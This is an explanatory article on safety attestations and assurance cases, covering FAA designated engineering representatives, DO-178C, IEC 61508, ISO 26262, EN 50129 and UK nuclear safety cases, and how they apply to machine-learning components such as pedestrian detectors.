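# Assurance cases and named attestations for the safety of machine-learning components in critical systems

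## What an attestation, an assurance case and a machine-learning component are

Safety engineering is the work of keeping machines from injuring people or damaging property and the environment. In its stricter fields, such as aviation, railways, medical devices and road vehicles, a person or organisation must state which safety requirements a product meets before it enters service, and must hold evidence for this that others can examine. This statement is an attestation. An assurance case is the written reasoning that connects the evidence to the conclusion, and it is called a safety case when the conclusion concerns acceptable safety. Both practices were developed for hardware and hand-written software. Engineers now have to work out how far they suit machine-learning components, the parts of a system that get their behaviour from data, such as the pedestrian detector in a self-driving car.

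### From "our braking system is safe" to an attestation

Nobody can check the assertion "Our braking system is safe", because it doesn't specify which car, how heavily loaded, on what road or with how much wear. The word "safe" is also ambiguous. *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC for people who draft standards, warns that the public takes "safe" to mean protected from all hazards. Engineers mean protected from recognised hazards that are likely to cause harm, and some risk always remains. The guide advises replacing the word with the objective where possible, as in "slip resistant floor-covering" instead of "safe floor-covering".

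For car brakes, the objective is already numerical. *Standard No. 135; Light vehicle brake systems*, in the eCFR (the online edition of US federal regulations), requires a car to stop from 100 km/h within 70 metres. For lower test speeds, the limit in metres is 0.10V + 0.0060V², where V is the speed in km/h. These limits depend on the test conditions. Testers make six stops on a dry, nearly level track, with the car at its maximum rated weight and again lightly loaded. The brakes start at between 65 and 100 °C, the force on the pedal stays between 65 and 500 newtons, and no wheel may lock for longer than a tenth of a second above 15 km/h. The limit from 100 km/h rises to 85 metres if the antilock system has failed and to 168 metres if one hydraulic circuit is lost.

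With a requirement of this kind an invented carmaker, Alder Motors, can demonstrate something. Its rewritten statement has six parts.

| Part | The statement about the brakes |
|---|---|
| Issuer | Alder Motors; signatory: its head of chassis engineering, by name |
| Object | Service brakes of the Alder 3, hardware revision C, brake software 4.2 |
| Requirement | Stop from 100 km/h within 70 m (US Standard No. 135, cold brakes) |
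| Evidence | Track report 118: six stops at each of two loads, longest stop 66 m |
| Conditions and assumptions | Dry, level road and no failed brake parts; owners replace worn pads; production cars have the same brakes as the test cars |
| Consequence if false | Alder Motors withdraws the statement, stops deliveries, tells owners and repairs their cars |

The requirement, the evidence, and the conditions and assumptions together form the stated basis of the attestation. The issuer line makes it a named attestation, one for which an identifiable person or organisation is accountable. If the attestation omits the object, a reader can mistakenly apply the result for software 4.2 to software 4.3. If it omits the assumptions, a driver with bald pads, or a factory that has switched to a cheaper pad supplier, can believe that the 66-metre figure still holds. The consequence gives the signatory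 a reason to read report 118 before signing, though it adds no information about the brakes.

An ordinary supplier's declaration covers only some of this. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2004), the general standard for such declarations, requires at least a unique number, the issuer's name and address, the object, the statement itself, the requirements, the date and place, the signatory's name and function, and any limit on validity. The supplier must base the declaration on tests, inspections or similar work, but doesn't have to mention the results in it, so a reader with a correct declaration may still have to ask for the evidence. The declaration doesn't have to state consequences either, but the issuer must have procedures for reviewing it after a significant design change, a change in the standard, a relevant change in the company's ownership or management, or news that the product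 may no longer conform.

The consequences of an attestation often come from the law, not the document. The United States Code's *Certification of compliance* (2020) requires a carmaker to certify, on a label permanently fixed to each vehicle, that the vehicle complies with the applicable safety standards. A person may not issue the certificate if, "in exercising reasonable care", they have reason to know that it is false or misleading in a material respect. That wording makes it hard for an issuer who never looked at the evidence to plead ignorance.

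### Who attests, and what the statement is worth

The standard vocabulary comes from ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), which engineers usually call ISO/IEC 17000. It defines attestation as issuing a statement, based on a decision, that someone has demonstrated that specified requirements are fulfilled. A person must carry out a review before the decision, considering whether the tests and inspections were suitable and adequate and what their results mean. Report 118 on its own is therefore not an attestation, however good its numbers are. A specified requirement is any stated need or expectation, whether detailed or general. An attestation to a vague requirement can therefore be proper, but it is only about as useful as the requirement.

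The kinds of attestation differ by issuer:

- A first party provides the object, as Alder Motors provides its brakes. First-party attestation is a declaration.
- A second party has a user's interest in the object, like a taxi company that buys a fleet. The vocabulary has no special word for second-party attestation.
- A third party is independent of the provider and has no user's interest. Third-party attestation is certification.
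- Accreditation is third-party attestation about the assessors themselves: a body with recognised authority confirms that a certifier or laboratory is competent, impartial and consistent in a particular kind of work.

These labels depend on who controls the assessor and whose interests the assessor represents. If Alder Motors hires a consultant to audit its own factory and controls the consultant's work, the audit is still first-party. ISO/IEC's examples place regulators who protect consumers under the second party because they represent users' interests, so a government approval is not automatically a third-party certificate. American law requires carmakers to "certify" their vehicles, but in this vocabulary they issue declarations. ISO/IEC's declaration standard discourages the word "self-certification" because readers could mistake such a statement for the work of a certification body.

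Certification is not better than declaration in every respect, because an outside certifier usually knows less about the product than its manufacturer does. But the manufacturer also has the most to gain from a favourable answer, and the declaration standard contains two modest remedies for this. It recommends that someone other than the signatory review the results, and it makes clear that citing an outside laboratory does not reduce the supplier's responsibility. Accreditation addresses the opposite worry, that the outsider is incompetent or too friendly. The accreditation body must itself be trusted, however, and its authority may come from a government, from contracts or merely from acceptance in the market. The International Accreditation Forum (IAF), which worked at the international level above these bodies, ceased operations on 1 January 2026 and now refers enquirers to a successor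 organisation, Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated.

ISO/IEC 17000 attaches a warning to its definition of attestation. A statement of conformity conveys assurance that the object fulfils the requirements, but "such an assurance does not, of itself, provide contractual or other legal guarantees". A buyer whose Alder 3 needs 90 metres to stop cannot win a case on the statement alone and must base the claim on something else, such as the sales contract, product-liability law or a statute like the American one. The words "of itself" leave legislators and contracting parties free to attach duties to a statement, and in safety-critical industries they commonly do.

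After an attestation is issued, assessors can repeat their checks at intervals, which ISO/IEC 17000 calls surveillance. The issuing body can also temporarily suspend the statement, for all or part of what it covers, or withdraw it.

### Hazard, risk and integrity level

Someone has to work out what could go wrong before anyone can choose a requirement. ISO/IEC's safety guide defines harm as injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. A hazard is a potential source of harm. Risk combines the probability of the harm with its severity. The probability depends on how much people are exposed to the hazard, whether the hazardous event occurs, and whether anyone can then avoid or limit the harm.

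When a brake line bursts, the hazardous event is the leak, and the exposure is the time that people spend in or near moving cars. The chance of avoiding a crash depends heavily on what still works. Most cars have brakes in two separate subsystems, so a leak in one leaves the other working and the car still stops, though badly. This explains the odd-looking 168 metres in the US standard. Splitting the brakes lowers the risk without making leaks rarer.

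The guide defines safety as "freedom from risk which is not tolerable", and tolerable risk as the level that people accept in a particular context, based on the current values of society. The standard of safety is therefore partly a social judgement, and it changes over time. The guide calls for a review of the tolerable level when new technology or knowledge makes further improvement affordable. An engineer can measure a stopping distance, but deciding whether 70 metres is good enough also requires a judgement about what risk is tolerable.

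Engineers sort a system's functions into integrity levels. The worse the harm a failure could do, the higher the level and the stricter the rules for developing and checking the part. In a car, brake control has a high level and the seat heater a much lower one. *Systems and software engineering* (ISO/IEC/IEEE, 2025) formally defines an integrity level as a degree of confidence that a system meets a claim about the reduction of a risk. It notes that specialist communities have not agreed on what "integrity" means in this term, and that an integrity level is closely related to, but different from, the likelihood that the claim holds.

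The reason for this caution is clearer with software. Brake pads wear out, and records from many cars show how often they fail. Software does not wear out, and its failures are systematic, which in the ISO/IEC/IEEE vocabulary means that they occur consistently under particular conditions and originate in the specification, the design or a similar cause. If version 4.2 of a program miscalculates pressure at exactly 0 °C, it will do so every time, in every car. Past failures are a poor guide to a fault that nobody has triggered yet, so the rules at a high integrity level deal largely with how people specify, write, review and test the program.

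### An assurance case in three lines

An assurance case is, in the 2025 definition, an auditable document or other artefact that gives a convincing and sound argument for a claim, on the basis of tangible evidence and in a given context. For the Alder 3 the smallest possible one has three lines:

The **claim** is that an Alder 3 with brake software 4.2 and no failed brake parts stops from 100 km/h within 70 m on a dry, level road. The **argument** is that load, pedal force and brake temperature determine the stopping distance, the tests covered the permitted range of each, and production cars have the same brakes as the test cars. The **evidence** is track report 118 and the factory's inspection records for brake parts.

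A claim is a true-or-false statement that limits the value of a clearly defined property, for a stated time and under stated conditions. "Our braking system is safe" does not qualify because it gives no measurable property and no conditions. Evidence is the data to which the argument refers. People most often leave out the argument, although much of the support for the claim depends on it. Suppose the factory changes its pad supplier in March. Every figure in report 118 remains true, but the claim has lost its support because the argument's sentence about production cars is now false. People can see which changes invalidate the argument only if they have written it down.

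The formal definition is strict because ISO/IEC/IEEE use "sound argument" as logicians do, to mean one with true premises and a conclusion that cannot be false if those premises are true. Twelve good stops do not guarantee a thirteenth in that sense, and no finite set of tests could. The same document partly solves this problem by allowing a claim to include a limit on its own uncertainty. Alder Motors could claim that a stop exceeds 70 metres in fewer than one in a thousand cases and argue for that figure. Most real engineering arguments are of this weaker kind.

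A full case for a vehicle or an aircraft breaks one broad claim into many narrower ones, and engineers often draw them as a diagram, for instance in Goal Structuring Notation. The case sets out the argument for a claim, and an attestation makes a signatory accountable for the claim. Either can exist without the other. For example, a signed label on a vehicle's door pillar may have no written argument to support it.

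### Components learned from data

A driver applies the Alder 3's brakes by foot. In June 2026 NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, proposed adapting the brake standard to vehicles without manual controls and keeping the stopping distances for all of them. Ganesh Shete, a specialist in vehicle compliance, pointed out in Automotive Testing Technology International that August that such a test can establish that the vehicle stops once it receives a command to brake, but not that the software monitoring the road issued the command in time. At 100 km/h a car covers nearly 28 metres every second, so a command that comes one second late lengthens a 70-metre stop to almost 98 metres, even if the brakes pass every test.

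Much of the software that monitors the road is machine learning, which differs from code written by a programmer. A brake warning is a simple example of written code. A carmaker may meet one of the brake standard's warning requirements by lighting a lamp when the supply pressure in a brake power unit drops to half its normal value. A programmer can write a line of code that reads the pressure, compares it with half the normal value and switches on the lamp. A reviewer can then compare that line with the sentence in the regulation and see that they match.

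Nobody can write the corresponding line for a pedestrian, because a camera delivers each picture as a grid of numbers, and engineers have no rule in terms of those numbers that covers a child in a raincoat, a man in a wheelchair and a woman half hidden by a van. So they collect a large set of pictures and have people mark where the pedestrians are. They then take a general-purpose formula f with many adjustable numbers, called weights (w), which start more or less random. A training program runs a picture x through the formula, compares the output f(x, w) with the human marking y, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. It repeats this many times over the whole collection to find weights that make the average error small across all the examples. The engineers then usually freeze the weights and measure the error on pictures kept out of training.

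The result is a machine-learning component, a bounded part of the system whose behaviour engineers fitted to data instead of writing it out. The ordinary code around it still reads the camera and passes on the output, and reviewers can check that code as usual. But the component's weights are numbers, sometimes many millions of them, and no single weight corresponds to a sentence in a specification. Reviewers therefore lose the link from requirement to code that made the warning lamp easy to check.

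The examples partly replace the specification, and the component has had no chance to learn what they leave out. If the collection contains no pictures of people on crutches, the detector may or may not find such people. The formula produces an output either way, normally with no sign that the picture is unfamiliar. A programmer can correct the lamp's threshold without changing the rest of the program, but retraining a detector on additional pictures can change all its weights, including those behind answers that used to be right.

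A frozen component still fails systematically, in that the same picture will generally produce the same mistake, but engineers often cannot describe in advance which pictures those are. They instead report a rate, such as three missed pedestrians in a thousand, which holds only for conditions that resemble the test pictures. An attestation therefore has to state its conditions carefully. For automated vehicles, these include the operational design domain, meaning the places, weather, speeds and traffic in which a system is designed to work. The attestation also has to identify the component's weights, because two detectors with identical source code can behave differently if their weights differ, and a version number for the program would not distinguish them.

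## Named signatories and independent assessors in safety standards, 1938 to 2018

An attestation needs a signatory who can judge the evidence, and the people who understand a new aircraft best usually work for the company that builds it. Since before the Second World War, the US government has therefore authorised some of those people to sign on its behalf. Standards for factories, cars and railways mostly require the developer to make the case for safety and an assessor with some independence from the project to judge it.

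### How private engineers came to sign for the regulator

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies every new type of aircraft in the United States. The applicant must show that the design complies with the regulations, and the FAA must then find that it does. Each finding of compliance ties specific engineering data to one rule, and a new airliner must satisfy hundreds of detailed rules.

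The government never had enough engineers to make all these findings itself. The FAA's chronology of delegation lists as the first private designees fifty doctors who became aviation medical examiners in 1927, three decades before the agency existed. Congress passed a law in 1938 with private help in certification in mind, and the first designated engineering representatives (DERs) followed in 1940. A DER is a private engineer who makes findings for the regulator in a technical field such as structures, engines or electrical systems. A company DER works for a manufacturer and may approve only its data, while a consultant DER may work for any client. The company DER is hard to classify in the ISO/IEC vocabulary because the manufacturer pays the signatory while the regulator controls the authority to sign.

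At a congressional hearing in 1973, Representative Jack Brooks said that "it appears the regulated are regulating themselves" and asked for exceptionally critical oversight. The head of the FAA replied that the law recognised a practical necessity. The chairman of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, said that the problems it had seen generally came from how people ran the programme rather than from the idea itself.

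GAO's *Aviation Safety* (2004), a review by Congress's audit office, counted about 13,600 designees in 18 programmes, who performed 90 percent of the FAA's certification activities. The 90 percent includes medical examinations of pilots, so it does not measure how much aircraft design private engineers approved. On aircraft design specifically, auditors reported in 2011 that one unnamed manufacturer's designees had made about 90 percent of the compliance determinations for a new aircraft.

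### From individual designees to company units

The government had delegated work to whole organisations since 1956, under several programmes with different rules. A 2003 law required the FAA to develop a process for certifying design organisations, which led to the Organization Designation Authorization (ODA) programme of 2005, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Delegation of Federal Aviation Administration Certification Authorities to Aviation Manufacturers* (2019). ODA had replaced the older company delegations by November 2009.

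The FAA's *Establishment of Organization Designation Authorization Program* (2005) distinguishes the company that holds the authorisation from the unit of two or more people within it that does the delegated work. While doing this work, unit members are legally distinct from their employer and must follow FAA policy. The FAA can suspend or revoke the delegation at any time and for any reason. It denied that the programme introduced "any type of self-certification", and argued that approvals by delegated organisations were as good as its own. Of the 36 commenters on the proposal, 14 opposed it, including aviation workers' unions, and several wanted the money spent on more inspectors instead.

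The important change was that companies could pick their own signatories. The FAA appoints each DER, and under the older company programmes it also approved each appointment. *FAA Needs To Strengthen Its Risk Assessment and Oversight Approach* (2011), an audit by the US Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General, reports that once the FAA has accepted an ODA company's selection process, the company can choose unit members without the FAA's agreement, normally after a two-year trial period. The number of DERs fell from 2,725 in May 2004 to 2,052 in November 2010, when 84 organisations held the new authorisation.

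The legal separation can mean little in practice, as one case in the audit shows. A unit member found that an aircraft complied with the fuel-system rules, but FAA engineers said this reading ignored other language in them. They insisted that the manufacturer remove the person's authority. The manufacturer disagreed, and the unit member kept approving data in the FAA's name for nearly a year before the manufacturer agreed to a temporary suspension. The FAA made the removal permanent only after the auditors' visit.

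The FAA also did not look closely at most of the people who signed. The DOT Office of Inspector General's *FAA Lacks an Effective Staffing Model and Risk-Based Oversight Process* (2015) describes an inspector who was responsible for overseeing nearly 400 company signatories and reviewed the work of nine in a year. The auditors' statistician thought almost 60 would have been an appropriate sample. At suppliers, the FAA checked only 4 percent of the people who did certification work on its behalf. About half of the 123 findings from its audits of five companies were minor, such as paperwork errors. The report was published three years before the first of the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes made company delegation a public controversy.

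### Form 8110-3, line by line

A DER can approve technical data only by completing FAA Form 8110-3, which has thirteen numbered blocks. Its central declaration has hardly changed since the 1970 edition, FAA's *Statement of Compliance With The Federal Aviation Regulations*. The current edition, FAA's *Determination of Compliance with Airworthiness Standards* (2020), has a more fitting title, since it is the applicant who asserts compliance and the DER who determines whether the assertion is right. FAA's *Designated Engineering Representative (DER) Handbook* (2017) explains how to fill in each block of the preceding edition:

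| Block | Heading | What the DER enters |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Date | The day of the finding, or of the last finding if several DERs sign |
| 2–4 | Make, model, type | The product as its type certificate describes it, e.g. Boeing, 757, airplane |
| 5 | Applicant | The company that wants the approval |
| 6–7 | List of data | Number, revision, date and title of each report or drawing, and what the approval leaves out |
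| 8 | Purpose of data | The certification project, or the serial number of the aircraft under repair |
| 9 | Applicable requirements | Exact paragraphs and amendments, e.g. 14 CFR 25.1309(a), Amendment 25-123 |
| 10 | Certification | A fixed declaration and a tick for "approve" or "recommend approval" |
| 11–13 | Signature, number, classification | e.g. James Bullock, DERY-123456-NM, systems and equipment |

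Blocks 6 and 7 hold the data approved and most of the limits. One of the handbook's specimens concerns a stress report for a cabinet in a single Bell 222 helicopter. Its notes restrict the approval to structural aspects. They exclude section 29.853, the rule on cabin interiors and their resistance to fire, and they exclude the physical inspection of the finished interior. An owner who knows only that "the FAA approved the cabinet" could therefore install something that nobody has checked for fire. (The specimen also gives the stress report the impossible date 6-69-88, in a handbook that lists missing dates among the common mistakes.)

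In block 9, the DER must list specific rules rather than a generality such as "structural regulations," and may list only rules that the data in block 6 support. Each entry includes the amendment number because an older aircraft may have to meet an older version of the rule. Block 8 limits where the finding can be used. A repair approved for serial number 12345 is not approved for any other aircraft unless the DER has special authority to approve repairs for repeated use.

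The declaration in block 10 describes the data as "examined in accordance with established procedures and found to comply", but does not identify who examined them. The DER may use as many experienced engineers as the job needs, but takes responsibility for the result by signing, and may not sign until all the supporting data are available, understood and listed. The rules for tests are stricter, because a DER whom the FAA has authorised to witness a test must attend in person, though only for the critical conditions. A DER who ticks "recommend approval" must make the same determination as for a full approval.

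A DER uses these forms to approve data. The FAA or, in some cases, an authorised organisation later approves the design, and even a complete set of forms does not replace that approval. DERs have no power to interpret regulations, grant exemptions, decide which rules apply to a new design or determine that a condition is unsafe. An applicant who wants to use new or unproven technology must first settle with the FAA whether a DER should make the finding, and the agency usually approves plans for testing novel techniques itself. Both provisions would have applied to a learned component in 2018.

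Designated engineering representatives (DERs) are personally exposed to lawsuits over the findings they sign, because the FAA does not protect them. A DER who is pressured to approve bad data, or to approve data without enough time to review them, must report it. There is no official procedure for rescinding a signed form, so a DER who discovers a mistake after certification has to tell the FAA office in charge, which works with the manufacturer to correct it. If mechanics have already made a faulty repair, the only formal remedy is an airworthiness directive, a binding order to aircraft owners that the FAA may issue only under certain conditions.

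Members of a company unit use FAA Form 8100-9, which has the same title as the DER's form, *Statement of Compliance with Airworthiness Standards*. The declaration is nearly the same, but it refers to the limits of an authorisation rather than an appointment. The company holds the authority under which the member signs.

After a designated engineering representative (DER) signs a report, the FAA decides how much to check. It can examine the test data and analysis thoroughly, spot-check a few calculations or accept the report without further checks. A draft of the next edition of the FAA's *Designated Engineering Representative (DER) Handbook* states that FAA staff may vary their review according to their confidence in the applicant and the designee, while the designee must completely review all pertinent data. The DER may therefore be the last person outside the design team to read an entire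 stress report.

### DO-178C: what a software finding rests on

For software, block 9 usually contains two general rules: equipment must perform its intended function, and dangerous failures must be sufficiently improbable. Neither includes a method for checking a program, so engineers use DO-178C, a guidance document from the US standards body RTCA and its European counterpart EUROCAE. The European Union's aviation regulator, EASA, accepts DO-178C as a means of compliance in *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178*, if the applicant satisfies all the objectives for the software's level.

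The first edition of DO-178 appeared in 1982, according to *Explicate ’78*, a NASA study for the FAA (Holloway and Graydon, 2018). The 1992 rewrite, DO-178B, expanded the software levels and listed the objectives for each level in tables. The level depends on the worst effect that malfunctioning software could have on the aircraft. An objective is a result that the developer must demonstrate, such as "source code complies with low-level requirements". The committee finished DO-178C in November 2011, and regulators recognised it in 2013.

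| Level | Worst effect | Objectives | With independence | Structural coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 | 30 | Statements, decisions and single conditions |
| B | Hazardous | 69 | 18 | Statements and decisions |
| C | Major | 62 | 5 | Statements |
| D | Minor | 26 | 2 | None |
| E | No safety effect | 0 | 0 | None |

The 71 objectives divide into 7 for planning, 7 for development, 43 for verification, 6 for configuration management, 5 for quality assurance and 3 for liaison with the regulator. Published counts of the objectives that require independence differ. Rapita Systems, a British company that sells verification tools, lists 33, 21 and 8 for levels A to C, three more at each level than the usual count in the table. The usual count fits the standard's annexes, which require independence at level A for 25 verification objectives and all 5 quality assurance objectives,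 a total of 30.

Independence in DO-178C means mainly that somebody other than the author of an item verifies it. The verifier can be a colleague on the same team or a suitable tool. Quality assurance staff must also have the authority to get problems corrected. At level C, only the quality assurance objectives require independence, so programmers may verify their own code. Level A, the strictest level, has only two more objectives than level B, but twelve more of its objectives require independence, so most of its extra rigour comes from who does the checking.

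The developer begins with plans. Rapita Systems' *Efficient verification through the DO-178C life cycle* lists five, starting with the plan for software aspects of certification, which works as a compliance contract between the project and the regulator. The authority typically reviews the project four times: after planning, during development, during verification and at the end. The FAA's specimen form for software, which still cites DO-178B, lists only two plans as its data. A DER who signs that form approves how a company intends to work, possibly before anyone has written any code.

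To connect the documents, each requirement must be traceable up to its source and down to the code and tests that implement and check it. For example, if an aircraft needs a warning when it is close to the ground with its landing gear up, software engineers turn that system requirement into high-level requirements for the program. From level C upwards, they refine these into low-level requirements that a programmer can code directly. If a requirement has no code, the program is unfinished. If a low-level requirement has no parent, either somebody has added a function that nobody asked for, or the requirement is new and the safety engineers need to be told about it.

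Structural coverage looks for holes in the tests. Engineers write the tests from the requirements, run them, and measure which parts of the code the tests have exercised. Take a warning that should sound if the aircraft is low AND the gear is up, OR if the pilot presses a test button. By mistake, the programmer types OR in place of AND:

| Test | Low | Gear up | Button | Required | Faulty program |
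|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | No | Sounds | Sounds |
| 2 | No | No | No | Silent | Silent |
| 3 | Yes | No | No | Silent | Sounds |

Test 1 alone runs every statement, which satisfies level C. Tests 1 and 2 together make the decision come out both true and false, which satisfies level B. The faulty program passes both tests but would sound its warning on every normal landing. Level A requires modified condition/decision coverage, for which the tests must show that each condition can change the outcome by itself. The testers need test 3 to show this for "low", and that test exposes the mistake. With three conditions, four well-chosen tests out of the eight possible combinations can be enough.

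The software accomplishment summary comes last. In it, the applicant identifies the exact version of the software, compares the work done with the plan, lists the problems still open and states that the software complies. In the FAA's specimen form, the development process is not complete until somebody has approved this summary. The summary is the closest thing in DO-178C to an attestation for the finished program, although it covers the standard's objectives rather than safety itself.

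Holloway and Graydon tried to write out DO-178C's unstated argument for why meeting its objectives should give confidence in the software. They found that the argument relies fundamentally on a separate safety process and on the system requirements, and that the reasons linking the evidence to the conclusions are often hard to discern. Software can therefore meet every DO-178C objective even if a requirement is wrong.

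DO-178C does not give a failure rate for software. Tables of its levels often list 10⁻⁹ per flight hour beside level A, but that is the limit for failure of the whole system. Rapita Systems acknowledge that engineers have no agreed way to calculate the failure rate of design errors.

### IEC 61508: numerical targets and the assessor's distance

IEC 61508, which the International Electrotechnical Commission first published between 1998 and 2000 and revised in 2010, is the general standard for electrical, electronic and programmable safety systems, and standards for particular industries build on it. It grades safety functions in four safety integrity levels (SILs) and sets a numerical target for each level. For a function that rarely has to act, such as an emergency shutdown valve, the target is the probability that it fails when needed. For a function that acts often or continuously, the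 target is the rate of dangerous failures per hour.

| SIL | Failures per call, rare use | Dangerous failures per hour, frequent use | Minimum independence of the assessor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | Person |
| 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | Person or department |
| 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | Department or organisation |
| 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | Organisation |

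If a chemical plant needs its shutdown valve once in ten years, and the valve fails at most once in 100 calls, an uncontrolled event should happen no more than once in 1,000 years on average. Failure records can support such a figure for hardware. For systematic failures, the standard instead prescribes development and checking techniques that become stricter with the safety integrity level (SIL). A "SIL 3" label on software shows which methods the developer used, but nobody has measured a failure rate of one in 1,000 for that software.

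The standard also requires a functional safety assessment, in which one or more appointed people judge whether the system is as safe as it needs to be. They must have access to everyone involved and to all relevant information and equipment, and they recommend acceptance, qualified acceptance or rejection. An independent person has no direct responsibility for the work under assessment, an independent department is separate from the departments that did the work, and an independent organisation is separate in management and other resources.

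Where the table gives two options, the more independent assessor is appropriate if the developers lack experience with similar designs, or if the design is unusually complex or the technology new. A team's first machine-learning component would probably meet all of these conditions. A large company can use an internal group as its independent organisation, instead of an outside firm, if the group's management and resources are separate from the project's.

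### ISO 26262: independence inside the carmaker

ISO 26262, first published in 2011 and revised in December 2018, adapts IEC 61508 to road vehicles. Its automotive safety integrity levels (ASILs) run from A to D, with D the strictest. Engineers derive them from the severity of the possible harm, how often the vehicle is in a situation where the failure matters, and how well the driver or others could control the outcome. A sudden loss of braking at speed is rated at or near D.

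The standard has three kinds of confirmation measure. In a confirmation review, somebody checks whether a key document, such as the hazard analysis or the safety case, gives convincing support for functional safety. A functional safety audit examines whether the project followed the required processes, and a functional safety assessment judges the safety of the whole item. A grade fixes how far the reviewer must stand from the work:

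- **I0:** the measure is only a recommendation, but anyone who carries it out must be a different person from the author.
- **I1:** the measure is mandatory, and a different person must carry it out.
- **I2:** the reviewer must also come from outside the team and report to a different direct superior.
- **I3:** the reviewer must be independent of the responsible department in management, resources and authority over release.

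For the functional safety assessment, the standard sets no requirement at ASIL A, but it sets I0 at B, I2 at C and I3 at D. The review of the hazard analysis needs I3 at every level, because the hazard analysis determines the level. If the engineers at Alder Motors rated a brake function A when it deserved D, every later check would be weaker, and the people doing those checks could follow the standard faithfully without noticing the error.

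An I3 assessor at Alder Motors could still be an Alder employee who works in another department under a manager with no say over the launch date. The assessor recommends acceptance, conditional acceptance or rejection of the item's functional safety. Someone else then releases the item for production, and the release document must contain that person's name and signature, the product's version and configuration, references to the supporting documents and the date. ISO 26262 separates judgement from accountability more clearly than Form 8110-3, where the DER both makes the judgement and is accountable for it.

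### EN 50129: the railway assessor

EN 50129 covers electronic systems for railway signalling. The European standards body CENELEC published it in 2003 and revised it in 2018. The supplier must produce a safety case in six parts: a definition of the system, reports on quality management, safety management and technical safety, references to related safety cases, and a conclusion. An independent safety assessor examines the case and its supporting evidence and writes a report. The railway's safety authority considers that report when deciding whether to accept the system.

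The assessor must be independent of the project team, so the engineers who designed, verified or validated the system cannot assess it. Under CENELEC's railway standards, the assessor may belong to the supplier's or the railway's organisation if the safety authority agrees. The authority reads the assessment and can refuse the system, whereas an assessment made inside a carmaker may not go to anyone with that power.

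Railway safety cases also turn assumptions into conditions that users must fulfil. A supplier can prepare one case for a generic product, such as a device that detects trains, another for a class of application and a third for a particular station. Each case includes its own conditions, such as a maximum temperature or an inspection every six months. The assessor of the station can rely on the earlier cases but must check that the station meets their conditions. Under this approach, Alder Motors' assumption that owners replace worn brake pads would become a condition that somebody is responsible for meeting.

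### What each signatory can know

The roles differ less in the honesty they demand than in what they put in front of the signatory:

| Who signs or reports | For what | How independent | What they must have seen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company DER | Listed data comply with listed rules | Manufacturer's employee, appointed by the FAA | All supporting data; critical parts of any test they witness |
| Member of a delegated company unit | The same, within the company's authorisation | Manufacturer's employee, usually chosen by the company | The listed data, under FAA-approved procedures |
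| Applicant under DO-178C | The software meets its plans and objectives | None; other people verify up to 30 objectives | Project records and open problems |
| IEC 61508 assessor | Judgement on functional safety | Person, department or organisation, by SIL | Whatever they need, with access to people and equipment |
| ISO 26262 assessor | Judgement on the vehicle system's functional safety | I0 at ASIL B, I2 at C, I3 at D | Safety documents, processes and safety measures |
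| ISO 26262 release signatory | Release of a stated version | No grade set | Safety case and results of the confirmation measures |
| EN 50129 assessor | Report to the safety authority | Outside the project team | Safety case and supporting evidence |

A company DER can know a stress calculation thoroughly and ask the colleague who made it. But a structures specialist cannot know whether the wiring behind the same panel complies, and the form doesn't require a finding on it. Whoever combines the separate findings has to notice anything they leave uncovered. Members of a company unit have the same inside knowledge as a company DER, and the company that employs them may also have chosen them.

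The applicant under DO-178C can know that the program meets its requirements, within the limits of the tests. The system's safety engineers must judge whether those requirements describe safe behaviour, and their mistakes carry over into the accomplishment summary. An assessor under IEC 61508, ISO 26262 or EN 50129 sees more of the whole system and can challenge the hazard analysis itself, but starts with less knowledge of the product and depends on what the developers wrote down or are willing to explain. IEC 61508 explicitly grants the right to question people, which is valuable because documents rarely record the doubts that a team raised and then dismissed.

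The person who releases a car has usually done none of the analysis. They can know that the required reports exist and that the assessor recommended acceptance, and they can refuse to sign if a condition remains open. No signatory can know how people will maintain and use the product afterwards, which is why the railway practice of passing on explicit conditions is useful.

For a learned component, a DER could list a file of weights and a test report in blocks 6 and 7 and cite the general equipment rules in block 9. In 2018, however, aviation had no established procedure for examining the weights, so the declaration in block 10 had little to refer to. Code coverage would not have helped much, because a few pictures can exercise almost every line of the code that runs a detector without testing how it behaves on other pictures. The draft aviation standard ED-324/ARP6983 is an attempt to supply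 the missing procedure.

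## Safety cases and the notations for writing them, 1957 to 2011

British regulators used safety cases for reactors and oil platforms before railway suppliers wrote them under EN 50129. After each of several accidents, companies that ran hazardous plants had to do more of the work of showing that the plants were safe, and inspectors did less. The companies' documents were often long and badly connected, and in the 1990s engineers began to draw the safety argument as a diagram.

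### Reactors and chemical plants

In October 1957 a reactor that made plutonium caught fire at Windscale, in north-west England. A month later the government assured the House of Commons that the accident had "no bearing on the safety of the nuclear power stations being built" (Hansard, 1957). Parliament nevertheless regulated the power stations first. Nuclear Engineering International's *UK celebrates 40 years of regulation* recounts that the first Nuclear Installations Act created an inspectorate for civil nuclear power and left out Windscale itself. The Act covered fuel processing from 1970 and the atomic weapons plants from 1997.

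Since the early 1960s a company has needed a site licence to install or run a reactor in Britain. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) is the inspectorate's successor, and its *The Purpose, Scope, and Content of Safety Cases* (2022) lists the conditions that now come with a licence. Condition 23 requires the company to produce an adequate safety case for any operation that may affect safety, and condition 15 requires it to review its cases periodically. ONR doesn't prescribe a format, but it expects a clear trail from claims through arguments to evidence, and it expects the people directly responsible for safety to own the case.

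In the early 1970s, an inspector was unhappy with the boiler design at Hartlepool, and the inspectorate stopped construction of the reactors there. The redesign took nearly 18 months and cost the national electricity utility a great deal. According to Nuclear Engineering International, the utility's worry about further demands late in construction led companies to write the case before they build and submit it as a preliminary safety report. ONR still requires such a report before safety-related construction starts, according to its *Licensing nuclear installations* (2026).

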